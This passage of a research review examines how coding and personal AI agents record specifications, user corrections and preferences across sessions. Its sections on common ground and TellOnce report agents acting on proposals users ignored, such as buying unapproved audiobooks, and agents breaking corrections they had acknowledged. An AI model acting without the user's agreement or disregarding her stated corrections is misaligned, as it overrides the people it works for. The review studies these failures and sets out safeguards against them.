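| Recovered specification, kept short | 2,117 | 4.81 |
| Recovered specification, standard | 6,960 | 5.06 |
| Recovered specification, with code details | 11,836 | 5.55 |

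The short version is about as long as the developer's summary but still scored higher, so length explains only part of the difference. The summaries were also at a disadvantage because developers write them for colleagues who have the code in front of them. The most detailed version did best partly because it copied more of the distinctive names and values in the original code (63%, compared with 39% for the standard version).

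The score of 5.06 is less impressive than it sounds. Only 37 of the 68 rebuilds passed all three checks. The tests, which make up half the score, are also lenient. When Paltenghi and Chandra ran the tests on the projects before the change, the tests passed in 58% of cases, so an agent that did nothing would average at least 1.7 points. The verification conditions were much stricter, and no project met all of its conditions before the change.

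A further step raised the average to 5.74. For each rebuild with less than a full score, a model compared the two versions of the code and rewrote the specification to cover a condition the rebuild had failed. Paltenghi and Chandra repeated this up to three times and kept each task's best result, so the average could not fall, and some of the rise is luck. The model's input also included the conditions used to grade the next attempt.

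They don't list what the recovered specifications had missed, but 26 of the 31 imperfect cases improved at least once in these rounds, which suggests that many of the gaps were details the first version could have included. When they compared repeated rebuilds, two agents that failed from the same specification wrote code almost as similar to each other as two that succeeded. An unclear specification apparently leads agents to the same wrong reading, so a user can't detect ambiguity just by having two agents build the program and checking whether they agree.

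The method could be a useful test in a specification loop, run before the scaffold discards the conversation. A fresh agent would build from the approved specification, and another model would check the result against conditions taken from the user's messages. If "skip the legal folder" were missing from the specification, the agent's script would probably archive the contracts and fail the check.

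Using a recovered specification as the official record is riskier. Paltenghi and Chandra treat whatever the developer accepted in the session as what she wanted. Suppose the office manager hadn't noticed that a script overwrites one budget.xlsx with another, and accepted it. A model reading that code could record the overwriting as a requirement, and later agents would preserve the bug. She would have to review the specification to catch this, and no one reviewed the specifications in the experiment. Paltenghi and Chandra leave the question of whether people can review them well to future work.

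### Detecting an undone correction

Users keep asking for corrections once they can try the program. Each time the model makes a change, it may undo an earlier one. *CODEMEM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that looks for these reversals in the code itself instead of relying on a summary of the conversation.

CodeMEM has two memories. The context memory holds the parts of the project relevant to the current request. After each turn, software keeps the functions and classes connected to what the new code calls and drops the rest, and a model decides whether the next request needs more. The session memory holds the history of each function the model has written. Each entry contains the user's instruction, the resulting code, what changed since the previous version and a short note on the change. The model writes the note only after the user's next message arrives,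 so it can take their reaction into account.

CodeMEM compares syntax trees to find which parts of the code the model added or deleted. A syntax tree represents code as nested parts. For example, a function might contain an "if" statement, which contains a condition and an action. The comparison ignores differences in spacing.

Let $\Delta_t^+$ be the parts added at turn $t$ and $\Delta_t^-$ the parts deleted. The new code conflicts with an earlier turn $i$ if

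$$(\Delta_t^- \cap \Delta_i^+) \cup (\Delta_t^+ \cap \Delta_i^-) \neq \varnothing$$

In other words, the model has deleted something it added at turn $i$ or restored something it deleted at that turn. CodeMEM skips earlier turns whose instructions were nearly identical to the current one, since such reversals are normal when a user refines a single request. If CodeMEM finds a conflict, it shows the model the earlier entry and has the model write the code again.

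In one test conversation, the user asked for a function that sets a maximum message size. In the second turn, she asked for it to raise an error if the size was invalid, and the model added a check. In the sixth, she asked only for the code to follow Python's style guide. The model tidied the function but dropped the check. CodeMEM detected that the model had deleted the lines it added in turn two, and the model's second attempt restored them.

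The main test had 40 conversations with nine instructions each, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the code.

| Memory | Latest instruction followed | All instructions so far followed | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 41.1% | 38.4% | 34 |
| Mem0 | 32.5% | 24.8% | 67 |
| CodeMEM without the conflict check | 44.2% | 41.4% | 36 |
| CodeMEM | 46.1% | 42.8% | 54 |

The third column is the average share of instructions that the code met, not the share of conversations in which it met them all. CodeMEM's reported improvements of 12.2% and 11.5% over the full conversation are relative, and equal 5.0 and 4.4 percentage points. Most of that gain remains without the conflict check, so more of it comes from better selection of code and history than from catching reversals. The check matters more as a conversation goes on. By the ninth turn, the code met 44.4% of the instructions with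 the check and 40.8% without it. Mem0 did worse than keeping the full conversation.

On a second test, where the user only said the answer was wrong and asked for another, CodeMEM solved 51.7% of tasks by the third attempt, while the full conversation reached 50.9% by the fifth.

The conflict check doesn't distinguish reversals the user wanted from accidental ones. When the office manager replaces 90 days with 60, the model deletes a number that it added in round 1, and CodeMEM would flag this just as it would flag the loss of the legal exemption. The model then has to choose which of the two to restore. The test instructions never contradicted each other, so the results don't show how often it would choose wrongly. A ledger that marked the 90-day limit as withdrawn would identify that deletion as intended.

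The check also misses a correction that stops working while its code remains. For example, the model might add a step that archives every folder and place it before the line that skips the legal folder. That line is still in the syntax tree, so CodeMEM finds no conflict. Only a test that runs the script would expose the problem.

### Whether to write the specification first

Critics of specification-first development object to its cost, to documents going stale and to the delay before the user sees a working program. The cost of the extra model calls is the least serious of these problems. SpecFirst added $3.31 per program with GPT-5.5, which is less than a developer earns in a few minutes of reading. The time the user spends is a more serious problem, particularly when the tool turns a small bug fix into 16 acceptance criteria, as Böckeler found.

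Staleness is also a problem, as the example of the 30-minute login session showed. Defenders reply that tests can tie the document to the code, because a test based on a clause fails when the program stops satisfying it. This works for clauses that have good tests, but in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, agents' own tests caught only about half of the faults. AfterVibe offers another partial remedy by deriving a new specification from each session that changed the code. The new specification is up to date, but it comes too late to prevent a mistake, and it may record what the code does rather than what anyone wanted.

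The critics' best argument is the delay in feedback. People often find it easier to judge a program than a description of one. The office manager might read "moves old files to an archive folder" and approve it, then see on the first run that one of her two budgets has disappeared. Even Abenhaïm, whose 717,725-line program worked on the first run, changed his mind about part of the interface once he could use it. The gains that Feng and colleagues found from building in stages also support this argument.

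An agent can often afford to write an early version of the program, show it to the user, and throw it away. In SpecFirst, the coding stage cost less than $3 per program on average. Defenders of refining the specification first argue that a sentence takes less work to fix than a program. This was clearly true when people wrote the code, and the evidence on split instructions still gives it some support, because models tend to patch a wrong first attempt instead of replacing it. That is a reason to discard the early code, but not a reason to hide it from the user.

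The studies show that writing down the correct behaviour before coding modestly improves the program when that behaviour is fixed and the agent can look it up. AfterVibe also reports that a few pages of prose can contain most of what another agent needs to rebuild a change. Neither study had users correct a document on some tasks and a running program on others, so whether users give better feedback on a document or a program remains open.

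A compromise would be to use early code to find out what the user wants. The agent builds a rough version from a short draft of the specification, the user tries it, and the agent adds her corrections to the specification. A new session then writes the final program from the specification alone, without the rough version or the conversation about it. For the office manager, the trial run should use a copy of the shared folder, since the first draft of her script deleted files.

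## Deciding what to write into long-term memory

An approved specification includes the office manager's corrections, but it covers only one script. If she asks for another next month, in a session that starts without the first conversation, the agent will know about the legal folder only if something about it was saved in persistent memory, meaning text or records that outlast a session. Saving everything doesn't solve the problem, because some of what she said concerned only this script, some applies to the whole drive, and much of the specification was the agent's own idea.

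### From a correction to a stored rule

Before saving a correction, the agent has to detect that the user has made one, decide how widely it applies, and reconcile it with what is already in memory.

Corrections can be hard to notice because people rarely announce them. "Where have the contracts gone?" is a correction phrased as a question. *MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui et al., 2026) describes a memory system that handles two kinds of feedback. In explicit feedback, the user corrects the memory itself, as in "You have my archive limit wrong, it's 60 days." In implicit feedback, the user corrects the agent's work without mentioning memory, as in "skip the legal folder".

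For explicit feedback, MindMemOS compares the user's statement with the conversation and any related memories, searching once more if these aren't enough. It then adds a memory, updates one, deletes one or does nothing. Implicit feedback goes through a background process after the exchange. A model looks for replies in which the user objected to the agent's output and sorts each objection by how long it should last:

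- A task-temporary correction, such as "keep the log to one page this time", stays out of long-term memory. It can still prompt the system to delete a memory that had wrongly turned an earlier one-off request into a rule.
- A scenario-specific correction goes into memory together with the conditions under which it applies.
- A long-term correction goes in as a general fact, preference or limit on the agent's behaviour.

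Liang and colleagues offer little evidence that this works. They report the effect of feedback on only one test question, about which invitation a user would accept. The model wrongly chose a board-game afternoon before the feedback and correctly chose coffee with one friend afterwards. They acknowledge that one case doesn't establish a general gain.

They did measure a separate clean-up process, called dreaming, which merges duplicates and archives memories that newer ones contradict. On a test of contradictory facts, it raised accuracy from 54.5% to 58.5% with GPT-5-mini. The later fact was always correct in that test, but a later instruction doesn't always replace an earlier one. If the office manager says "just delete the temp files this once", a system that always keeps the newest instruction would drop "archive, never delete". A safer policy is to remove a rule only when the user explicitly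 retracts it, as *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does.

### How far "skip the legal folder" reaches

The office manager didn't say how long the legal folder should stay off limits, or for which work. The agent could save her instruction for this task, for this project (the shared drive), or for everything it does for her, and any of these choices can be wrong.

| Scope the agent chooses | What she meant | What goes wrong later |
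|---|---|---|
| This task | Leave that folder alone in anything you do on this drive | A new script that compresses old files compresses the contracts too |
| This project | Leave it out of the tidying | A new backup script skips the folder, so there is no copy when the disk fails |
| Always | Leave it alone on this drive | A tool that checks the company website for broken links skips the site's "legal" folder, which contains the privacy policy |

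Neither a narrow nor a broad scope is a safe default for stored feedback. If the scope is too narrow, the user usually notices when she has to repeat herself, though some damage may already have been done. An overly broad scope can go unnoticed for months because the program simply does less than it should.

Knowing why she said it would help the agent apply the exemption. If the lawyers need the contracts to stay where they are and open normally, the agent shouldn't archive or compress them but can still back them up. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a format in which each rule has a scope, a rationale and a link to the review comment that prompted it, and one-off typos don't become rules. A recorded reason lets a later agent judge cases that nobody foresaw. The office manager gave no reason, so the agent would have to ask for one instead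 of making it up.

Task-level corrections need no long-term storage, because the specification already contains them. Current coding tools provide separate places to store corrections with wider scopes. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code reads one instruction file for all of a user's projects and another that a project's whole team shares. It also keeps its own notes on the user's corrections for each repository, so a correction it saves automatically applies only to that project unless someone moves it.

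Project scope can also affect other people. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026), a user's Copilot preferences follow her across repositories, while a fact about a repository applies to everyone who works on it. If the legal exemption were saved as a shared fact, and a colleague in the legal department wanted to tidy that folder, his agent might skip it. Copilot now shows users whether they are about to save a preference or a repository fact. GitHub explains that Copilot also stores each repository fact with references to the supporting code and checks them before using the fact. A preference is harder to check because the code can't show whether she still wants the folder skipped.

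### What the user and the agent have established

In the cases so far, the user said what the agent saves. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to things the agent said. It borrows from research on conversation the idea that a statement becomes common ground only once the listener has shown that she understands and accepts it. On this view, an arrangement between a user and an agent is established if the user accepted it and hasn't changed it since, and if the present case falls within the limits she set.

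Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement. In one, it offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. Five versions of the history differ in what happens next:

- She makes it the default.
- She ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans.
- She agrees, but only for friends from her painting class.
- She agrees and changes her mind in a later session.
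- The assistant never makes the offer.

Later, a colleague from work invites her to birthday drinks. The agent should accept without asking only if she made the arrangement her default.

The researchers spread these scenarios over histories of 18 sessions, each covering about two to five months of a fictional user's life. They replayed the sessions in order through two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which wrote to memory in their usual ways. Hermes reviewed its memory after each session, while OpenJarvis extracted facts after each turn. They then froze the memory and started every test from the same copy, so that actions in one test couldn't affect the next.

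| Agent and model | Accepted proposals kept in memory | Ignored proposals kept in memory | Share of kept ignored proposals recorded as confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 89% | 65% | 97% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 41% | 98% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 62% | 22% | 86% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 28% | 29% | 100% |

The figures in the last column, 86% to 100%, apply only to proposals that the agent kept. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all ignored proposals that ended up as false records of the user's wishes, which ranges from 19% to 63%. OpenJarvis kept accepted and ignored proposals at almost exactly the same rate, so the user's reply seems to have made no difference to what it saved. When a user accepted a proposal for certain cases only, OpenJarvis included that restriction in the stored version 4% to 11% of the time.

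A case from the same study, involving a different memory system called LangMem, illustrates how this happens. The assistant suggested buying audiobooks narrated by their authors, and the user replied by asking when her passport expired. LangMem recorded that she "prefers author-narrated audiobooks" and that she had chosen one. All four models that worked from this memory later bought an author-narrated book without checking with her.

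### What switching memory on changes

Chen and colleagues count two opposite errors. False common ground occurs when the agent carries out a proposal that the user ignored, as if she had agreed to it. Redundant confirmation occurs when the agent asks her to confirm something she has already accepted. They ran each agent with and without memory on the same cases.

| Agent and model | Change in false common ground (points) | Change in redundant confirmation (points) |
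|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | +14 | −24 |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | +11 | −12 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | +6 | −23 |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | +4 | −6 |

Memory removed more needless questions than it added unauthorised actions, but the two errors aren't equally harmful. For Hermes with Qwen, assuming users accept and ignore equally many proposals, memory is worth having only if an unauthorised action does less than about 1.7 times the harm of a needless question ($24/14 \approx 1.7$). Few people would consider a mistaken purchase less than 1.7 times as harmful as a needless question.

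The assumption of equal numbers probably favours memory. In a sample of 395 proposals from real chatbot conversations, users explicitly accepted 7% and ignored 24%. In another 41%, they carried on with the proposed activity without saying yes. Such a reply may authorise the current step, but it is weak evidence of a lasting preference.

The models also acted on ignored proposals when they were given the whole conversation, so bad records aren't the only cause. When Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek the proposals alone, it handled both the accepted and the ignored version correctly in 7% of pairs. Explicitly labeling each proposal as accepted or ignored raised that to 41%.

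### Why a specification is especially exposed

An assistant makes occasional proposals in ordinary chat, but in a specification loop it proposes most of the text. If the office manager comments on five lines of a 30-line draft, she leaves 25 proposals unmentioned. If her agent saved ignored proposals at the same rate as OpenJarvis with Qwen, it would record about ten of those 25 as her preferences. The ten could include the rule about skipping files over 1 GB, which she never asked for and which later spoiled the video team's script.

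By approving the finished document, she has accepted those lines for this program, at least formally, but she hasn't asked for them anywhere else. For example, someone who approves a specification that names the log file archive.log isn't expressing a preference about log files in general. A memory process that treats an approved specification as a list of preferences would therefore make the same mistake as LangMem, although the approval would make its evidence look stronger.

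The remedy is to record who proposed each line and what the user said about it, and to copy into long-term memory only what can be traced to the user's own words. This is another reason to keep the labels that Buddy, the SpecBench agent, removes from its final document.

### Which instruction takes precedence

Even accurate memories can conflict with each other or with a new request. Deng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report*, give an unusually clear set of rules for this, written for a voice assistant:

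1. A current request takes precedence over a stored preference. If memory says 60 days and the office manager asks for 30, the script uses 30.
2. A preference she has stated takes precedence over one the system has inferred. If she asked for a log, the agent keeps writing it even if she never seems to open it.
3. The system can't automatically re-add a preference she has rejected.
4. A delayed background update can't overwrite a newer correction.

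The system also infers a preference only from consistent evidence across several sessions.

Rule 4 keeps a background process from overwriting a newer value with an older one. A process might start reading Monday's conversation, where the limit is 90 days, and finish after she has changed the stored limit to 60. Without a check, it would change the limit back to 90. A common safeguard is to give the record a version number. The process reads the number when it starts, and if the number has changed by the time it is ready to write, it must start again from the current record.

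To follow Rule 3, the system has to keep a record of rejected preferences. If it only deleted them, the next pass could infer them again from the old conversations.

Rule 1 needs the most care. A request for 30 days could replace the stored 60 or be an exception for one script, which is again a question of scope. A vague request to free up more space doesn't conflict with the exemption for the legal folder, so the rule should apply only where the agent can't satisfy both instructions.

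These rules are sensible, but nobody has shown how much they help. The experiments in the report measured how well the assistant carried out commands in a car, not how well it managed conflicting preferences. The rules also don't rank a personal preference against a project's convention. Claude Code gives project rules higher priority by loading them after personal ones, but this only sets the order of text in the prompt, and Anthropic warns that if two rules contradict each other, the model "may pick one arbitrarily". Resolving the conflict in software before either rule reaches the model would be more dependable.

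### Preferences carried over from another project

A preference can be accurate and current but still belong to a different project. *PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 general-purpose models for a similar problem, checking whether memories from one part of a user's life affected answers about another. In the worst combination, memories about education influenced answers to health questions in 61% of cases, on a cautious estimate. The most common pattern was a broad theme linking two unrelated subjects. "Disk space" could be such a theme for the office manager's agent, since it connects her shared drive with the video team's. The benchmark didn't test coding projects, so the rate there may be quite different.

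*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 people who use coding agents on several projects. When they switched projects, they typically copied their old instruction documents with few changes, and ten said this often led to unexpected behaviour.

A memory entry may make sense only when read with the entries around it, which complicates the obvious fix of separating memories by project. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) set aside one dataset for this reason. In one of its notes, "she" had begun weekly therapy, but only an earlier note identified her. "Skip that folder too" would be just as useless on its own, so the agent should name the folder and the drive when it saves the rule.

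Some rules are worth reusing in other projects, and MemoSync, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built, adapts them to the new project. In their example, a developer has a rule from a billing service to recalculate order totals before creating a payment. The tool first reduces it to a general principle, that the server should never trust a total sent by the customer's browser. It then rewrites the principle for an online shop and shows the developer all three versions with a proposed scope. Of the rules for the office drive, "archive, never delete" might also suit the video team's drive, while "skip the legal folder" should apply only to the office drive.

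### Asking without asking about everything

MemoSync saves information only after the user approves it. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with fully automatic memory and with a shared text file, in a study where 132 people built parts of two rental websites.

| Memory | Task score | Match between stored text and what the user wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 47.7% | 77.6% |
| Shared text file | 51.1% | 66.2% |
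| MemoSync | 59.8% | 88.0% |

Reviewed memory scored higher on both measures, though participants rated the match themselves and may have been more generous to entries they had approved. It already led in task score in the first session, so memories from earlier work can't explain the whole lead. Explicit scopes didn't help in the first session on the second project, where they should have mattered most. At the end of that session, 68.0% of MemoSync's entries had the scope the user wanted, against 69.7% with automatic memory. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two websites were so alike that carrying everything over did little harm.

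The approach takes a lot of clicking. MemoSync users inspected or changed something about 96 times in a study lasting just over two hours, or roughly once every 80 seconds. They didn't report a heavier workload than the others, but they were paid to take part. Several of the nine developers who used the tool for a week on their own projects wanted fewer confirmations. One thought their stated preference for camelCase names should go straight into personal memory. Even that preference may not apply to every project, because the usual convention in Python is to use underscores.

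People who face too many prompts stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of the 290 reports it examined, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Those prompts were about actions, but prompts about memory could easily have the same effect. If a user approves a memory without reading it, the approval creates new false common ground, because the memory is now recorded as confirmed by the user. The agent also shouldn't learn preferences from such approvals. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

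An agent can ask fewer questions by waiting until the answer matters. Chen and colleagues propose a Grounding Layer, which keeps a ledger of arrangements that records who proposed each one, whether the user accepted it and within what limits. The agent's own proposals stay "pending" until the user accepts them. The software checks the ledger, and then the original conversation, only when the agent is about to do something with consequences, and it blocks the action if the user still needs to agree. With LangMem as the underlying memory, this cut the rate of unauthorised actions from 44% to 8% for Qwen and from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek. Qwen still mishandled at least one case in about half the pairs that matched an accepted proposal with an ignored one. In a test with another memory system, checking the original conversation without a ledger worked about as well for Qwen, though not for DeepSeek.

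The office manager's agent could treat scope the same way. It would save "skip the legal folder" in her own words, filed under the shared drive, with a note that she hasn't said which tasks this applies to. When she asks for a backup script, the agent would find the note and ask just one question, whether backups should skip the folder too, at a time when she can see why it matters.

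## Getting a stored correction followed in later tasks

The office manager's agent has saved her rule "archive, never delete" in her own words, filed under the shared drive. A month later, in a new session, she asks for a script that frees up space there. The saved rule helps only if the scaffold includes it in the model's context and the model then follows it. Agents often fail to follow such rules. In one recent test, they broke nearly half of the preferences that applied to their work, even with every rule in context.

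### Finding the rules that apply

The simplest way to read memory is to load a whole instruction file at the start of each session. This puts every rule in the model's context, and agents tend to follow rules in such a file better than rules in chat messages. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) found no sign that a single rule gets lost in a long file. In 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, McMillan tested an arbitrary rule to begin every function with the comment "@tracked". Without the file, the agent never wrote the comment. With it, the main model complied in 60% to 68% of functions, whether the file had 25 lines or 500 and whether the rule came first or last. A contradictory instruction in a second file made no measurable difference either.

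The type of task mattered more. Compliance was 84% when the agent wrote a single button and 45% when it reorganised existing code. Compliance also tended to fall during a session. When the agent built a dashboard, it marked 98% of the functions in one type of file if they were among the first three it wrote, but only 14% if they came sixteenth or later. McMillan noticed this decline only during the analysis, so it needs replication. If the result is replicated, loading a rule once at the start isn't enough for a long job.

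A file can also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents follow an old file over code that contradicts it, even when they detect the conflict. Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions fixed this. Instruction files mix rules, which the agent should obey, with descriptions of the code, which it should check. A saved correction can contain both. "Skip the legal folder" is a rule, but it assumes that a folder called "legal" exists. If a colleague renames the folder "contracts", an agent that relies on the file without checking it may archive the folder because the rule still names "legal".

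Many memory systems instead retrieve the few stored items most similar to the current request. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a forerunner of today's systems, a method called CIPHER, and named the general set-up PRELUDE. The agent drafts a summary or an email, and the user edits it. If the edits are substantial, a model writes a short description of the preference that would explain them, and the software stores it with a numerical representation of the source document. For the next document, CIPHER finds the most similar past documents, merges the preferences stored with them and adds the result to the prompt.

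Over 200 rounds with GPT-4 as the simulated user, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The simulated user wanted a different style for each kind of document. Two other methods learned a single preference for all documents, and on summaries they led to 20% and 35% more editing than learning nothing.

Retrieval suits this task because documents of the same kind resemble each other, but a correction such as "archive, never delete" may apply to requests that have little in common.

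Selecting rules by scope avoids that problem. Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce to make coding agents learn from corrections. It has a model read every active rule with its scope and conditions, in batches of up to 32, and pick the ones that apply. In a test on 16 tasks, the model found 93.3% of the applicable rules in a library of 47, but 80.0% in a library of 497. The share of its picks that were correct also fell, from 84.8% to 70.2%. If the agent recorded the wrong scope when it saved a rule, the model will rely on that wrong scope.

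### Having a correction and obeying it

Zhou and colleagues use the term "access–compliance gap" for the difference between having a preference available and following it. To measure it, they collected 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. The transcripts contained 142 cases in which the user corrected something the agent did. The researchers made 19 new tasks with 29 checks from complaints that had come up repeatedly, and built the agents' memories from the other 123 cases. In one example, the user wrote "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." The new task doesn't mention cleaning up, and the check looks for leftover files at the end.

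The table gives average compliance across six models.

| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit scopes, checked during the work | 70.1% |

Agents given no rules passed almost a third of the checks, presumably because some preferences match what a model does anyway. Showing agents all the rules closed 34% of the remaining 68.4-point gap to a perfect score, and using scoped rules with checks closed 56% of it.

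Leaving out irrelevant rules made no real difference, so they don't explain the failures, at least with only 29 rules. Agents often acknowledged a correction, or repeated the rule in their plan, and then didn't follow it in the finished work. In other cases they treated the preference as less important than completing the task. Kruthof found the same failure in research proposals, but here the user had made the correction in an earlier task.

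People wrote the plain-language rules by hand, while Mem0 built its own memories from the records, so retrieval alone doesn't explain the 12-point gap between them. The last condition adds both a more precise statement of each rule and a check, and the experiment can't separate their effects. All the preferences came from one user, so the percentages may not apply to other people.

### From a correction to a check

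Rombaut distinguishes between a line in an instruction file that tells the agent to run the tests before committing its changes and a loop in the scaffold that actually runs them. TellOnce tries to give a user's corrections the second kind of support:

1. A model looks for a possible correction in each user message. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user meant, and it has to support its interpretation with exact quotations from her message.
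2. The model compares the correction with the existing rules, then adds, revises or replaces a rule if necessary. An instruction such as "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" doesn't become a rule. Neither does a correction whose meaning or scope remains unclear.
3. A model decides how to check the rule. Ordinary code can check a few simple requirements, such as a word limit. For most others, the model writes criteria for another model to apply, covering when the rule applies, what evidence the judge needs and what counts as a violation. If it can't produce a reliable check, the agent still sees the rule as guidance.
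4. The model tests each check on three to nine examples that it writes itself. Some comply with the rule, some violate it and some fall outside it. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended labels. TellOnce activates the check only if the labels agree and the check gets every example right.
5. In later tasks, the scaffold can run the checks before an action, after the agent writes a file and before it delivers its reply. It can block the action or ask for a revision, usually up to three times per user message. The agent can appeal against one judgement per delivery.

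For the office manager, a check before each action could stop the agent from running a delete command. Checking the finished script is harder, because a model that reads the code would probably detect a line that deletes files but might miss one that overwrites budget.xlsx. When a check lacks enough evidence, it returns "unknown" and TellOnce lets the work go ahead.

Many rules may never get a check. Zhou and colleagues tried the third and fourth steps on 31 clearly stated rules. For 19 of them, the system couldn't observe enough to judge compliance reliably, and the model correctly declined to write a check. Of the other 12, eight got a check that passed all its examples, so only about a quarter of the 31 rules would have been enforced automatically. When a model did apply written criteria, it made 3 errors in 48 judgements.

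Errors in recording rules add to errors in selecting them. In a separate test, TellOnce faithfully recorded 105 of 120 lasting instructions (87.5%). If recording and selection errors are independent, the right rule reaches the agent about 82% of the time with a library of 47 rules ($0.875 \times 0.933$) and 70% of the time with 497 ($0.875 \times 0.800$).

### Results on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested the whole system on two benchmarks that are not mainly about programming. ClawArena consists of questions and small tasks in a workspace whose files change over time, and the part of MemoryArena they used is about planning group travel. Three simulated users, each with a hidden list of preferences, corrected the agents during learning tasks. The researchers then froze the agents' memories and gave the agents new tasks without corrections.

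The violation rate is the share of questions on which the agent broke at least one applicable preference. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems. The "rules only" column gives the results when the agent saw the relevant TellOnce rules as text, without any checks.

| Benchmark and model | Violations, no memory | PGMem | TellOnce, rules only | TellOnce | Task score, no memory → TellOnce |
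|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% | 77.4 → 77.2 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% | 77.8 → 78.5 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% | 74.0 → 72.9 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 57.5 → 56.3 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% | 93.3 → 91.7 |
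| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% | 53.7 → 53.4 |

Most of the improvement came from well-written rules. For the two GPT models, the written rules alone accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction in violations on ClawArena and nearly all of it on MemoryArena. Checks mattered most for Haiku on ClawArena, where they accounted for just over half of the reduction. Task scores hardly changed, and even with checks, agents broke at least one preference on more than a third of ClawArena questions.

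The results probably overstate how well the checks work. GPT-6 Luna played the simulated users, wrote and ran the model-based checks, and scored the final violations. If it misinterprets a preference the same way when checking and scoring, the agent will revise its work to fit the misinterpretation, and the scorer will count no violation. The scorer had no access to the checks or their results, but this doesn't remove errors they share. TellOnce also used extra model calls, and the researchers didn't give the other systems an equal budget.

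Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated user with five AI researchers at 790 moments in real conversations. The simulator gave a correction in 95% of the cases where a researcher did, and gave none in 94% of the cases where the researcher didn't correct anything. But when a researcher did make a correction, the simulator's feedback identified the right preference only 67% of the time. Real users may therefore give an agent different rules to learn than the simulator does.

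A third benchmark, SWE-Together, did involve coding, with feedback meant to improve the program rather than teach personal preferences. After learning from 60 tasks, agents with TellOnce scored 38.2 and 38.6 on their first delivery in new tasks, compared with 36.4 and 37.0 for the same models without memory. Feedback from a simulated user during the new task helped far more, raising the scores of the agents without memory to 57.6 and 62.8.

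### Fewer corrections over 20 sessions

Even when memory doesn't improve the result, it may save users from repeating themselves. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 100 simulated users, each with three preferences about how the agent should communicate, such as short answers or a summary at the end. The users brought the agent problems in maths, logic, medicine and general knowledge, with 20 sessions for each of five problem sets. After each session, the agent reviewed the conversation and updated its notes on the user. The scaffold loaded all the notes at the start of the next session, and a model picked out the relevant ones at each turn.

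The table compares agents without and with this memory, averaged over all sessions.

| Model | Problems solved | Times the user had to enforce a preference, per session | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.2% → 35.2% | 2.67 → 2.62 | 14.8 → 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% → 35.5% | 2.63 → 2.11 | 15.7 → 14.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% → 45.5% | 3.00 → 2.65 | 15.4 → 14.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8% → 46.4% | 2.98 → 1.96 | 16.0 → 14.5 |

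The weakest result seems to come from poor notes. When Mehri and colleagues trained the Qwen model to record everything the user had corrected, it solved 39.6% of problems and the user stepped in only 2.01 times per session. With Llama-3.3-70B, Mem0 helped less than these notes. It tended to store facts from the agent's answers instead of how the user wanted the agent to behave. Loading all past conversations was worse still. On medical questions, it lowered the share of problems solved from 45.8% to 44.1%, while the notes, at about a hundredth of the length, raised it to 50.0%.

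The gain in problems solved depends on an unusual rule. The simulated user keeps a draft answer and refuses to update it from any reply that breaks her preferences, however useful the reply is, so following preferences becomes part of solving the problem. Llama-3.3-70B solved about 62% of problems for users with no preferences and 42% for users with them. Memory recovered less than a quarter of that loss. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real users would probably take a correct answer from a badly formatted reply.

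Here too, the agent did not always follow preferences it had access to. When the researchers gave it each user's exact preferences at the start, the user still had to enforce them about 1.6 times per session. The agent with memory solved as many problems as the one given the preferences, but its users had to step in slightly more often.

Mehri and colleagues left coding out of their simulated benchmark because the simulated user couldn't play its role reliably, but they included it in a study of 19 people, who completed three sessions in a row with each version of the agent. By the third coding session, conversations averaged 6.3 turns with memory and 10.1 without, and satisfaction was 3.9 out of 5 with memory and 2.6 without. Most of the difference in satisfaction came from a fall in the rating of the agent without memory, which had started at 3.8. The researchers had assigned the main preferences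 and told participants to enforce them, which may have exaggerated the annoyance. Participants also found that restating a preference during a session worked better than relying on the agent's memory.

### Whether instruction files help agents solve tasks

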